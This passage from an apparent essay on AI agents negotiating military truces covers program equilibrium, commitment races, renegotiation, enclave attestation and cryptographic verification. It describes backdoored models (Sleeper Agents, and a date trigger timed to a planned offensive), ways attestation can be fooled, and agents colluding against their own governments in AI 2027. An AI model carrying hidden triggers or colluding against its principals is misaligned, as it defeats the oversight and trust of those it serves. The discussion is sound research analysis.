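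2. If it is the same program, disclose everything. If it is not, disclose nothing and fight.
3. After both sides have disclosed, divide the territory according to A's true chance of winning, and leave the weak point alone.

If A is strong, it gets 60 and B gets 40. If A is weak, it gets 35 and B gets 65. Either way, each side gets 10 more than it would from war. A can safely reveal the weak point because B's program will not order the strike. If B submits a different program, B learns nothing and has to fight without knowing where the weak point is.

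Each side discloses only if the other does. The programs can apply this condition without circularity because they can read and check each other's text before either discloses anything.

DiGiovanni and Clifton's main result extends far beyond this example. They prove that an outcome can be stable, in the same sense as a program equilibrium, if and only if it is feasible and gives each side, on average and given what it knows about itself, at least as much as it could secure while the others tried to punish it. Peaceful divisions that waste nothing therefore become possible even when B thinks A is very unlikely to be strong.

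An earlier theorem by the economist Françoise Forges also required that no side could gain by lying about its secrets. In the setting Myerson and Satterthwaite studied, this condition rules out efficient bargaining. DiGiovanni and Clifton can drop it because their agents can stay silent but cannot disclose anything false.

Programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves are fragile, as CliqueBot was. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also adapt Oesterheld's simulating program so that agents with differently written programs can exchange secrets and cooperate. The result is nearly stable, meaning that no side can gain more than a small amount by changing its program.

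#### Can an army prove its strength?

The construction depends on verifiable disclosure, but an army's strength includes ammunition, training, morale and the condition of equipment. A's program can only hand over records of these, and the records could be false. A digital signature would show who sent them, but not that the shells exist. Inspectors could count some of these things, but then B's generals, as well as B's program, would learn A's weak point. A would need a way to show its secrets only to the program, which sealed hardware might provide.

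B can also use what A discloses after the ceasefire ends. DiGiovanni and Clifton model a single encounter, with no later fighting. But if the program binds B for only 48 hours, B will still know A's weak point when that time is up. Full disclosure therefore suits a lasting settlement better than a short pause, unless A can move whatever it has revealed.

DiGiovanni and Clifton accept that current systems lack these abilities and present their theorem as an upper limit on how well agents could cooperate. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that conditional commitments of this kind require agents to reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical, and that different agents' commitments may be incompatible.

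Even perfect disclosure would leave the terms open. A program that gives 60 to a strong A can be stable, but so can one that gives it 51 or 69. If each side submits the version it likes best, the two programs do not match and the war continues.

### Two demands that cannot both be met

Suppose nothing is hidden any more. A submits a program that accepts no less than 68, and B submits one that accepts no less than 48. Each demand is acceptable on its own, since 68 leaves B with 32 instead of the 30 it expects from war, and 48 leaves A with 52 instead of 50. But the demands add up to 116, and there is only 100 to divide. Neither program can lower its demand, so the two sides fight, although both would have preferred a 60–40 split, or many others, to war.

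It may not have been foolish of either side to take the risk. If A accepts B's demand, it gets 52. If it insists on 68 and B gives way with probability *r*, A expects

68*r* + 50(1 − *r*) = 50 + 18*r*.

This is more than 52 if *r* is above one-ninth, or about 11%. The threshold is the same for B. Each side risks losing 2 to gain 16, so even a small chance that the other will yield is enough to make it insist.

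The Center on Long-Term Risk, the London research group where DiGiovanni and Clifton work, warns that credible commitments could worsen conflicts between AI systems by letting several parties lock in incompatible demands. Binding promises solve Fearon's commitment problem, but they create a new danger because a program that can't go back on its commitments also can't withdraw a threat.

AI systems that can read each other's code can still make incompatible demands. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two AI assistants choosing a time for a meeting. One principal prefers the first slot, the other prefers the second, and both find the third acceptable. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting. Suppose each side expects the other to submit a program that demands its own favourite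 slot but yields to any program that never yields. Each side's best reply is then a program that never yields, so if both reason this way, the meeting does not take place.

### Racing to commit first

If one side visibly binds itself to a demand before the other has decided, the other must either yield or fight. If A's demand for 68 is public and irrevocable at noon, B does best to take the remaining 32. B can foresee this, so it has a reason to bind itself by eleven, and A then has a reason to do so by ten. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI development, described this as the "commitment races" problem in 2019. He worried that agents would commit themselves before they had thought through the consequences. Faster machines could think more before a given hour, but they could also commit sooner.

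*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) sets out a more general model with two phases, separated by a moment called T, when both agents first know which program the other has committed to. After T, the programs bargain. Each reports its demand and what it will do if the talks fail, such as fighting or leaving the territory alone. If the demands are compatible, the sides divide the territory accordingly. If the programs lock in incompatible demands, each side does what it said it would.

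Before T, each agent can do one of three things at any moment:

- It can bind itself, wholly or in part. For example, it might rule out any share below 50, or hand over the negotiation to a successor that has to follow fixed principles.
- It can open or close the channels through which it would learn about the other side's commitments.
- It can prepare, by thinking longer or by developing the ability to make more sophisticated commitments.

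Closing a channel can be a way to seek a deal. Suppose A wants to submit a careful program but has not finished it. B might rush to commit to a high demand, hoping that A will adapt to it. If A visibly stops listening, B's demand cannot influence A, so B has less reason to rush. But B might stop listening for the same reason, and then both would commit without knowing the other's demand. An enemy that goes silent before a negotiation may therefore be trying to avoid pressure, although its silence would look much like preparation for an attack.

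B can avoid war by waiting to read A's program and then choosing a demand that fits, but it may get less this way because A can anticipate the move. A might write its program to demand 69 from any side that reads it before committing, and B would then do best to accept 31. If B instead commits to 48 without reading the program, it can expect more than 31 as long as the chance that A yields is above one in eighteen, or about 6%.

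It would therefore be a mistake to assume that the agents reach a Nash equilibrium, in which each side's program is the best reply to the one the other side submitted, and DiGiovanni's model does not assume this. To reach an equilibrium, each side would normally have to predict the other's program correctly, but here both may gain by committing before they find out what it is. Two capable agents could also make different reasonable guesses from the same evidence. When A demands 68 and B demands 48, the result is not an equilibrium, because A could have had 52 by accepting B's demand and B could have had 32 by accepting A's. An analysis that considered only equilibria in which each side makes one fixed demand would miss this war.

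However, DiGiovanni's model leaves out hidden strength, because he assumes that nobody has private information. He also assumes that every commitment is fully credible. The model covers only two agents at a time, so neither has a reputation to protect. He doubts that adding hidden information or weaker commitments would change which remedies look most promising, but he does not show that it wouldn't.

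### Changing what follows a clash

If neither side will lower its demand, they can still change what happens when the demands clash. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, consider players who act through representatives whose behavior they cannot predict. The players look for new instructions under which each of them does at least as well as under the old ones, however the representatives would have behaved. Such a change is called a safe Pareto improvement because it does not depend on anyone's estimate of how likely each outcome is.

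In Oesterheld and Conitzer's version, the players tell their representatives to consider only some of the available strategies and to value the outcomes differently from the players. Under certain assumptions about the representatives, finding a safe Pareto improvement this way is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows.

Powell's lottery is a simple example. A and B tell their agents to negotiate as before, but to draw lots whenever they would otherwise go to war, with a 0.6 chance that A gets everything. Each side then expects 10 more from a failed negotiation than from war. If the agents would have reached a deal anyway, nothing changes. Again, this works only if the loser cannot use its army to overturn the draw.

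The two sides also have to choose the same improvement. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2024) points out that A might accept only a lottery that gives it a 0.6 chance of winning, while B might insist on a fair coin toss. If they cannot agree, they fight.

### Renegotiating 68 and 48

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé designed programs that can make such improvements without a separate agreement between the two governments. Each renegotiation program contains an ordinary bargaining program, called the default, and a rule for replacing wasteful outcomes. It works as follows:

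1. Check whether the other side's program also renegotiates. If it does not, let the default deal with it.
2. Work out what the two defaults would do against each other.
3. If the result is wasteful, compare the replacements that the two sides' rules suggest.
4. If both rules give the same replacement, carry it out. Otherwise, do what the defaults would have done.

With demands of 68 and 48, the second step predicts a war worth 50 to A and 30 to B. If both rules divide the savings from peace equally, both give a 60–40 split and the sides avoid war. If A's rule gives 65–35 and B's gives 55–45, the replacement splits do not match, and the sides fight because they now disagree over the rules.

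In a more elaborate version, each side submits the set of all replacements it would accept, which makes a match easier. If the two sets overlap, both sides use the same rule to pick an outcome from the overlap. The rule must pick an outcome for which no alternative in the overlap is better for one side without being worse for the other.

Suppose A accepts any outcome that is better for it than war and leaves B with no more than 32, which is what A's original demand would have left B. B likewise accepts any outcome that is better for it than war and leaves A with no more than 52. No division of the full 100 is acceptable to both. The best outcome that both accept gives A 52 and B 32, with the other 16 going to neither. The unclaimed 16 might be a strip of land that both sides leave empty. Each side gets 2 more than it would from war, and neither gets more than the other's original demand allowed.

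This settlement wastes 16 of the 20 that peace saves, but it lets both sides keep insisting on their demands. A can also accept it without giving up a better deal. If B's set had also included the 68–32 split, that split would have been in the overlap, and the selection rule would have chosen it over 52 and 32.

Each side's set can also depend on the other's. If A's set were fixed, adding a modest outcome might save A from war with a stubborn opponent. But with a more generous opponent, the selection rule might choose that modest outcome over one A prefers. A program that can read the other side's renegotiation procedure can add the modest outcome only when the opponent is stubborn.

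### What the guarantee is worth

The empty strip is not guaranteed, because A and B might have submitted sets that do not overlap. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove a narrower guarantee. If both sides use these programs and the assumptions hold, each side gets at least the higher of two payoffs: the lowest it receives in any efficient outcome, and what it would have got from the two defaults. An outcome is efficient if no other feasible outcome would make one side better off without making the other worse off.

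This guarantee adds nothing for A and B, who could go to war without violating it. The defaults lead to war, which is worth 50 to A and 30 to B. Among the splits that both prefer to war, A's share never falls below 50 and B's never falls below 30, so the floor equals the war payoffs. Including splits that one side would reject doesn't raise the floor.

The guarantee becomes valuable when war is catastrophic. Suppose each side loses 80 by fighting, instead of 10. A then expects 60 − 80 = −20 from war, and B expects 40 − 80 = −40. The worst efficient outcome for either side is to surrender the whole territory and get 0, so the guarantee raises both sides' minimum to 0. Macé and colleagues give the example of mutually assured destruction, where both sides would rather yield to any demand than face annihilation. Under their assumptions, such agents avoid annihilation, though they may still waste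 everything they were fighting over.

DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that the floor cannot be higher in general, because some beliefs that satisfy their assumptions would make the sides refuse anything better, even if they could renegotiate repeatedly. The result is therefore more useful in a nuclear crisis like those in Payne's games than in a limited war that both sides can sustain.

It also depends on a long list of assumptions:

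- Each side can read the other's program exactly, recognise that it is a renegotiation program and rely on it to act as written.
- Both sides know each other's payoffs, so nobody's strength is hidden.
- The sides submit their programs independently and at the same time, and neither treats its own choice as evidence about the other's.
- The programs always finish running, and the sides can divide the stakes finely or use lotteries.
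- Both sides use the same selection rule. If they add outcomes to the overlap that are at least as good for both as the rule's current choice, the new choice must not be worse for either.
- A side that expects to do equally well either way chooses to renegotiate and submits the larger set.
- Each side is certain that the other will not bargain harder because it renegotiates, or because it adds outcomes at the guaranteed floor.

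The sides need a common selection rule, but DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that neither side gains anything by fighting over which one to use, because they can reach the same result under any rule by adjusting their sets. For example, both can leave in only one outcome.

The assumption that payoffs are known is a more serious restriction, because it excludes the hidden strength that made conditional disclosure necessary. DiGiovanni and colleagues expect that agents could combine the two methods by first disclosing their secrets and then renegotiating, but in the 2024 paper they leave this for later work.

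### Does a softer fallback invite higher demands?

The less harm a clash does, the less a side risks by insisting on a high demand. Suppose B can settle for 40 or insist on 48. If a clash leads to war, which leaves B with 30, insisting pays only if B thinks the chance that A will yield is above 10/18, or about 56%. If a clash leads to a 60–40 split instead, B gets at least 40 either way and might as well insist. A would reason the same way, so both would always ask for more.

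In reply, the longer version of *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* has A accept the softer fallback only if B bargains exactly as it would if the fallback were war. Because B's program is readable, A's program can check what B would demand from a version of A without the softer fallback. If B would demand 40 from that version but demands 48 from the real A, A withdraws the softer fallback, and incompatible demands lead to war. B therefore cannot profit by raising its demand in response to A's program.

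This check defeats a B that treats the two versions of A differently. It does not catch a B that demands 48 from everyone because it expects most opponents to have soft fallbacks. That B passes because it treats both versions alike.

DiGiovanni and colleagues add a second protection by keeping the fallback low. The outcomes A adds to its set never give B more than the guaranteed floor or what B would have got anyway, whichever is higher. In the original example this limit is 30, the same as war, so B has no new reason to insist, but the guarantee is also worth nothing.

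In the catastrophic war, the fallback gives B a payoff of 0 instead of −40. Without the fallback, B would insist on 48 only if it thought A was more than 91% likely to yield. With it, the threshold falls to 83%. The fallback does the most good in this kind of war, but it also makes insisting somewhat more attractive.

The theorem excludes this possibility by assuming that neither side expects the other to respond to the added outcomes by bargaining harder. In 2024, Macé and colleagues called this condition mild because B would gain nothing from such a response, but they have since dropped that description. B might well gain, since it may include a compromise such as 55–45 in its set while failure still means war, then remove it and hold out for something better once A's program ensures that B loses no more than the territory if bargaining fails. A could add the floor only if B does not shrink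 its set in response, but this version still needs a proof.

A softer fallback could be worthwhile even if it makes clashes more common. In the catastrophic war example, B loses 80 relative to a 60–40 settlement if a clash leads to war, and 40 if it leads to the fallback. B is therefore better off with the fallback unless clashes become more than twice as common. A loses 80 or 60, so its advantage disappears once clashes become a third more common. A government would need to test how much more stubborn its opponent's agents become with a softer fallback, and the opponent would have a strong incentive to appear more stubborn than it is.

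## Sealed computers: proving which model is running and bargaining over secrets

Readable programs can sustain a truce only if each side knows that the program it has read is the one the other side is running. Conditional disclosure also requires a place where a program can read an army's secrets without revealing them to the enemy's generals. Special hardware might meet both needs. Some processors contain an enclave, a part built so that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter what runs in it. An enclave can also produce an attestation, a signed report identifying the software and model it is running.

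*When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) surveys the available chips. Intel's older design protects part of a single application, while newer designs from Intel and AMD protect a whole virtual machine, a complete computer simulated in software. Nvidia's H100 extends the protection to the graphics processor, where most of a large model's computation runs.

### How attestation works

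Suppose A wants to know what B's machine is running. In outline, attestation has six steps:

1. The chip contains a secret from the factory and derives a signing key from it. The chip's maker issues a certificate confirming that this key belongs to a genuine chip.
2. As software loads, the hardware computes its fingerprint, a short string that changes completely if even one character of the software changes. Software that has passed this check can then fingerprint the model's weights and instructions.
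3. A sends B's machine a challenge, a random number that A has never used before.
4. B's chip signs a report containing the fingerprint and A's challenge.
5. A checks the signature against the maker's certificate and compares the fingerprint with a value the two sides agreed beforehand.
6. The report also covers a public key that the enclave has just created. A uses this key to set up an encrypted session with the enclave.

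Without the challenge, B could replace the software and replay an old report. Without the last step, B could run the approved agent in an enclave, pass on its report, and let a different agent negotiate. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar attack, in which an impostor reads a client's messages and relays them to the real service so that the client notices nothing wrong. One remedy, a protocol called RA-TLS, puts the report inside the certificate that two computers exchange when they open an encrypted connection, so neither can finish connecting without the check. *PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) explains and extends this protocol.

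The agreed fingerprint can leave some details of the negotiation open. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) describes a design in which the fingerprint covers the program that interprets the rules, while the rules themselves, such as prices, arrive later over the encrypted channel. Two governments could likewise approve one negotiating program and change their offers without approving it again.

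### Two agents that check each other

Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, built a system called Omega that attests an AI agent together with its model and its graphics processor. In their protocol a user checks a cloud service, so two enemy agents would have to run it in both directions:

1. Each side sends the other a fresh challenge.
2. Each machine creates a pair of keys, one private and one public. Two machines that swap public keys in this way can compute the same secret session key, which an eavesdropper cannot.
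3. Each processor signs a report covering the other side's challenge, a fingerprint of its graphics processor's own report, and a fingerprint of its new public key.
4. Each side sends its report to the other, along with the graphics processor's report, the public key and a record of the software that loaded at start-up.
5. If every value matches, the two machines compute the session key and start talking. If any value is wrong, they stop.
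6. During the talks, each machine can attach a smaller report to an answer, covering the agent, the model, the input and the output.

Enemies would be safer if each report covered both challenges and both public keys. Otherwise an attacker might try to join halves of two different conversations.

In Bodea and colleagues' measurements, attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds and the agent 1.6 seconds, or about 25 seconds in all. Attesting an input and output added about 0.2 seconds. Two sides working in parallel could check each other in under half a minute, a short delay if a ceasefire order needs 40 minutes to reach the last unit. Larger models take longer to fingerprint. If the 15.6 seconds were for the 8-billion-parameter model used in the prototype's other tests, a model a hundred times larger would take about 26 minutes at the same speed. The machine can store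 the result, so it would need to fingerprint the model only once.

Bodea and colleagues also used an automated prover to confirm that an attacker who controls the whole network cannot learn the session key or pass off a false result. The proof assumes that the chips work correctly, and the system does not protect against physical attacks or an owner who switches it off. The prototype lacked one of the planned layers of internal isolation, which the researchers estimate would add almost no delay.

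A report shows what is running, but not on whose behalf it may make promises. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding signed credentials that name an agent's developer, code, operator and place of deployment. The credentials also list what the agent may do, and each further delegation can only narrow that list. An agent authorized to pause fire in one sector for 48 hours could then prove this limit to the enemy, much as envoys once showed their "full powers". InterSAGE is still a proposal without measurements. Forough and colleagues found that several of the hardware parts looked mature enough for targeted use, but that no established system combined them end to end for AI agents.

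### Sealed negotiation

*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) uses enclaves to solve an old problem for inventors: an investor will not pay for an idea before seeing it, and has no need to pay afterwards. The inventor and the investor each send an AI agent into an enclave, the inventor's with the invention and the investor's with a budget. Inside, the inventor's agent shows the invention to the investor's agent, and they bargain over the price. If both accept, the enclave releases the invention to the investor and the money to the inventor. If either refuses, or time runs out, it deletes everything.

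The agents split the gain from trade equally. If an idea is worth 100 with the investor's help and the inventor could earn 50 from it alone, the price is 75. Stephenson and colleagues prove that with a secure enclave and loyal agents, in the only equilibrium the inventor discloses everything and the sale goes through. If the agents make random mistakes, the investor's fixed budget limits the damage. In their example, the investor still gains on average with errors up to one and a half times as large as it could tolerate without a fixed budget.

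#### Two armies in one enclave

In the running example, A cannot prove to B that it is strong (0.6) rather than weak (0.35) without revealing a weak point that B could strike. Suppose instead that both sides load their records of troop numbers, ammunition and positions into an enclave, and that A's records include its weak point. The agents inside estimate the odds and divide the territory 60–40. The enclave then releases these terms and deletes the rest.

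An inventor hands over the secret at the end of the deal, whereas armies would want to reveal only the terms. B's generals could infer from the 60–40 split that A's chance of winning is about 0.6, but they would not learn where the weak point is. Because B would still not know this after a 48-hour ceasefire, sealed negotiation could suit short pauses for which open disclosure would be too dangerous.

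If B offers 45 and the enclave reports no deal, B still learns that A expects more than 45 from fighting on. As with repeated offers, the two sides would have to limit the number of sessions so that B could not work out A's minimum. They should also have the enclave answer at a fixed time, because a quick refusal might suggest that the two sides were far apart.

#### When the data are false

An investor's agent can test an invention inside the enclave, but an army's agent can bring only records of its tanks, which the enclave cannot verify. Sasaki and colleagues point out that an attested enclave can receive tampered data from the application that feeds it, so their protocol attests that application too. This would protect a file on its way into the enclave, but the army could still have falsified the file beforehand.

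If a weak A loads the records of a strong army and nobody notices, it gets 60 instead of 35. B can foresee that every weak A would do this, so the enclave's verdict is no more informative than an unverified claim of strength, despite the expense of attestation. B still believes that A is probably weak, as it did at the start.

How good would the checks have to be? Let *v* be the probability that B catches a forgery, and suppose that B then breaks off the talks and fights. War is worth 0.35 × 100 − 10 = 25 to a weak A. By forging its records, A can expect

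60(1 − *v*) + 25*v* = 60 − 35*v*,

compared with 35 for telling the truth. Honesty is at least as good if *v* is 25/35 or more, which is about 71%.

The enclave can help B reach that figure. B could load its own intelligence, such as satellite counts of A's vehicles, and have the program compare it with A's records. A would not learn what B knew or how B knew it. But satellite images do not show morale or the quality of ammunition, and armies have long used decoys to fool observers. Both sides would probably still need inspectors to check these things.

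#### Do agents know that they are sealed in?

A language model has no way to sense whether it is inside an enclave and can only read messages claiming that it is. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, tested how ten models respond to such messages. Each model played an inventor's agent answering questions from an investor's agent. Another model scored how much of the invention each answer gave away, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything. Across 2,000 runs, the average scores were:

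- 0.30 when the instructions did not claim that there was an enclave;
- 0.45 when they claimed that there was one;
- 0.47 when an attestation check also passed;
- 0.09 when the check failed.

Every model disclosed less after a failed check. A passed check had mixed effects. Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclosure rose from 0.24 to 0.64, but GPT-4o disclosed much less than it had with only the bare claim. The researchers simulated the result of the check rather than performing a real attestation. They also assumed that an agent that discloses more trusts its surroundings more, which may not be true of every model.

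The rise from 0.30 to 0.45 is the more dangerous result for an army, because an enemy could make the same claim without having an enclave. It would be safer to have ordinary software check the attestation and withhold the secrets from the agent until it passed. Even then, the agent might not use the protection well. In an earlier trial with the board game Diplomacy, Bottazzi and Park found that models formed fewer and weaker alliances when they could negotiate in a simulated sealed setting.

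### What the seal leaves unproved

#### The chip's maker

Both enemies have to trust whoever made the chips. Sakurai (2026) explains in *TEE Anchor* that the maker can certify a chip's signing key because it knows the key or the secret from which the chip derives it. The maker could misuse this knowledge to approve a false report. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are American companies, so a country at war with the United States or its allies would have good reason to refuse their certificates.

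Several designs are meant to spread this trust. According to *AI Identity* (2026), a system called CrossGuard lets an Intel enclave and an AMD enclave attest to each other without shared trust infrastructure. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) criticises dependence on central authorities and points to a design in which agents from different organisations check each other directly. These designs can remove a central checking service, but each side still has to trust the maker of the other side's chip. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) also lists trust in the hardware vendor as part of what determines how strong the evidence is.

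Stephenson and colleagues suggest splitting a secret among enclaves from several providers, so that nobody can reconstruct it without the help of *k* of them. If each provider's breach has a probability *p* of detection, and *C* is the penalty for being caught, a secret is safe up to a value of

*k* × [1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ]/(1 − *p*)ᵏ × *C*.

(The preceding line of their derivation uses a different probability, apparently by mistake.) With *p* = 0.5, one provider can safely hold a secret worth *C*, and three together can hold one worth 21*C*. In a war, a government that orders a company to open an enclave can also protect it from punishment. The penalty *C* is then close to zero, and so is the value of any secret the scheme can protect. The two sides would need providers in rival countries, chosen so that no single alliance controlled *k* of them.

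#### The machine's owner

In 2025 researchers disclosed practical attacks that let someone with physical access to a machine break the protection of current enclaves. Sakurai does not expect new hardware to fix the problem soon and concludes that users need to know who is keeping the machine. In his design, the organisation that guards a computer signs a certificate for its processor's unique number. Anyone checking an attestation can then confirm that it came from a machine in that organisation's care. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds in his tests.

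This works well for a bank that trusts its cloud provider. Between enemies, B's own army would guard B's machine, and it would have a strong motive to open it. An attestation from a machine the enemy holds is therefore weak evidence at present, however carefully the two sides check it. Sealed negotiation has the same weakness, because A would be loading its secrets into a computer that B could take apart.

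#### The model's behaviour

A fingerprint shows that a file is the one the two sides agreed on, but not what the model in it will do. The same weights can behave differently under different instructions, so the fingerprint has to cover the instructions too. If B keeps its instructions secret, A learns only that they have not changed since the last check. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) warns that, in business computing, an agent can take a series of steps that are each within its authority and still bring about a result nobody approved.

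One way round this is to attest something simpler than the model. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes an enclave that runs a public program, which may take secret inputs. Anyone can read the program, compute its fingerprint and compare it with the one in the attestation report. B could attest a short, readable program of the kind Lin and colleagues propose, and keep its model and instructions secret.

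#### Backdoors that nobody can find

If A had to rely on the model itself, it might ask for a copy of the weights and search them for a backdoor, behaviour that appears only in response to a secret trigger. Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that such a search can be hopeless. They gave two kinds of backdoor construction.

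The first kind can add a backdoor, triggered by a digital signature, to any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories). Someone who can only send inputs to the model cannot efficiently find any on which its output differs from the clean version's, though reading the code could reveal the part that checks signatures.

The second kind hides the backdoor even from someone who has the complete model and its training data. The trainer follows the normal procedure and tampers only with the random numbers that the procedure starts from. Distinguishing the resulting model from one trained honestly would require solving mathematical problems that cryptographers believe are infeasible. The proofs cover only particular kinds of small network, such as those where training adjusts only the last layer. They do not show that anyone can hide a backdoor this well in an ordinary large language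 model, or that every backdoor is undetectable.

Kalavasis and colleagues (2024) later extended undetectable backdoors to a much wider range of networks, but their method requires the trainer to scramble the model using indistinguishability obfuscation, which Stephenson and colleagues describe as still largely theoretical. In the same year, Goldwasser and other co-authors showed that for some kinds of task a user can cancel a backdoor's effect without finding it.

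Experiments with language models have used much simpler triggers. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Some of the same researchers later found that simple measurements of these models' internal activity could reveal when they were about to misbehave. But Anthropic had planted the backdoors itself and had not tried to hide them from such measurements, whereas an enemy would. In a war, a date trigger could let an agent keep every truce until the morning of a planned offensive.

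#### The forces outside

As with readable programs, B's generals can ignore a valid agreement unless engineers have built B's weapons to obey the enclave.

The machine's owner also controls its power supply and network. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) develops ways to prove that an agent's output is genuine even if the owner is hostile, but accepts that the owner can still withhold an output, delay it or see it first. If B owned the machine, it could see that the talks had failed and attack before A received the news. A could treat a missing message as a refusal, but it would not know whether B or A's own jamming had blocked the message.

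### Other ways to get the same assurance

The alternatives to trusted chips replace the chip maker with mathematics, with several independent computers, or with people.

#### Cryptographic proofs

A program can produce a mathematical proof that it ran correctly, which anyone can check much faster than they could repeat the work. A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing beyond the statement it proves, so B could use one to prove that a particular model had produced its answer without showing A the weights. Nobody would have to trust a chip maker or whoever held the machine.

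The main drawback of these proofs is how long they take. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang needed just under 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. The proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. Newer methods are probably faster, but frontier models are far larger. A 15-minute delay might be acceptable for a single final offer, but not for a fast exchange of proposals.

Proofs can also replace the sharing of secrets, but Stephenson and colleagues see two further problems. First, the side requesting a proof may leave out a requirement that matters. A buyer who asks for proof that a machine can lift 10,000 pounds, expecting a forklift, might receive an elephant, and B might ask A to prove that it has 500 tanks but forget to ask whether they have fuel. Second, some answers are themselves valuable secrets. During the Second World War, just learning that a controlled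 nuclear chain reaction was possible would have helped rival programmes. As with an enclave, the proof would also be about A's records of its tanks, which might be false.

In secure multi-party computation, the two sides calculate a result together from encrypted pieces of their data, without either seeing the other's data. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data without decrypting them. Forough and colleagues estimate that both methods make computation roughly 100 to 10,000 times slower. A model reply that normally takes 10 seconds would take between 17 minutes and 28 hours.

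Small calculations are much more practical. In 2008 Danish farmers used multi-party computation to trade sugar beet contracts without revealing their bids. If A and B could agree on a short formula that divides territory according to troop numbers, they could probably run it this way without an enclave. Language models could argue about the formula beforehand without access to either side's secrets. But one side may receive the result first and quit before the other gets it. Cryptography cannot completely prevent this when there are only two parties.

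#### Repeated execution

Several parties can also run the same program and compare the results, which Grigor and colleagues list among the main ways to verify a computation. This needs no special hardware, but with three parties it takes about three times as much computing. Repeating the work only if somebody disputes the result takes less computing, but the two sides then have to wait for the dispute period to end. The program must give exactly the same output each time, which takes extra care with language models because small differences between machines can change the wording.

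Repeating the negotiation in several states makes the result harder to corrupt but the secret data more likely to leak. Suppose three neutral states run the negotiation and each has a 10% chance of secretly working for one side. The chance that a majority are dishonest is 2.8%, but all three have to see the secret data, and there is a 27% chance that at least one leaks it. With five states, the chance of a dishonest majority falls to 0.9%, while the chance of a leak rises to 41%. This method is therefore much better suited to applying public rules, such as deciding from shared sensor records who broke a ceasefire, than to comparing military strength.

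For agents that use a commercial model over the internet, Grigor and colleagues favour a notarised transcript. It proves that a particular company's service sent a particular reply, and the exchange typically takes less than three times as long as an ordinary request. Both armies would have to trust that company to run the model it advertised and to keep their messages secret.

#### A shared machine on neutral ground

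The two enemies could instead share one computer in a neutral country. Each side could choose some of the computer's chips at random from a larger batch and take others apart to look for tampering. Guards from both sides would watch the room, and neither side could open the machine alone. These measures address the physical attacks that make an enclave in enemy hands so unreliable. Both agents could run on the machine and attest to each other there, and the neutral host could use Sakurai's certificates to prove to each government that it was communicating with the machine in the guarded room.

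Arms control offers a precedent for the basic idea. Britain and Norway developed a device for inspecting nuclear warheads that measures an object's radiation and shows only a green or a red light. The warhead's owner wants to be sure that the device leaks nothing else, and the inspecting country wants to be sure that nobody has rigged it. Building it together addressed both concerns. But that device performs one narrow check with fairly simple parts, whereas a server running a language model is far too complex for either side to inspect completely.

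Nobody appears to have published a cost for such a site. The hardware would be cheap by military standards, since a server that can run a large open model costs a few hundred thousand dollars. Most of the money would go to guards, inspections and secure communications. The larger problem is that the site takes months of cooperation to set up, so enemies would have to build it before the war or during a long stalemate. The host country could also seize the machine, and either side could jam the link to it when the talks were going badly.

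#### Inspection by a third party

A neutral inspector could examine each side's model, code and hardware and tell the other side only whether they met the agreed standard. An inspector can also visit depots and count shells, which none of the computing methods can do. The cost depends on how much there is to inspect. The International Atomic Energy Agency spends roughly €150 million a year from its regular budget checking that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, with the consent of governments that are mostly at peace.

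Both sides have to trust the inspector with their secrets, and the inspector may still miss a well-hidden backdoor. An inspection also covers only the day it takes place. Attestation can help with this last problem if the inspector publishes the approved model's fingerprint and an enclave then shows that the same file is still running. Every correction to the model would change the fingerprint and require another inspection, so an army that found a dangerous fault during a ceasefire would have to choose between leaving it in place and running a version the enemy had not approved.

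## Agreements that serve the agents instead of their principals

Inspections and sealed hardware can show each side that the other is running the agreed model, but not whose interests that model will serve. An agent with its own goals could use the same tools to make a reliable bargain with the enemy's agent at its own government's expense. Cooperation that serves the agents and harms their principals is called collusion. *AI 2027*, the most detailed published scenario of a truce made by AIs, is largely about collusion. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published it in April 2025.

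*AI 2027* is a scenario, so it can show how collusion might work but is not evidence that it will happen. Kokotajlo and his co-authors compare guessing the strategy of systems smarter than people to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. They call the story a forecast, not a recommendation. Kokotajlo and Lifland note that even in 2025, the team's median date for human-level AI was somewhat later than the story's.

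### Two endings

An American company called OpenBrain is racing a Chinese one called DeepCent. By autumn 2027, OpenBrain's researchers have circumstantial evidence that their best system, Agent-4, is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend. A committee of company and government officials must decide whether to keep using it, and the story splits at this point.

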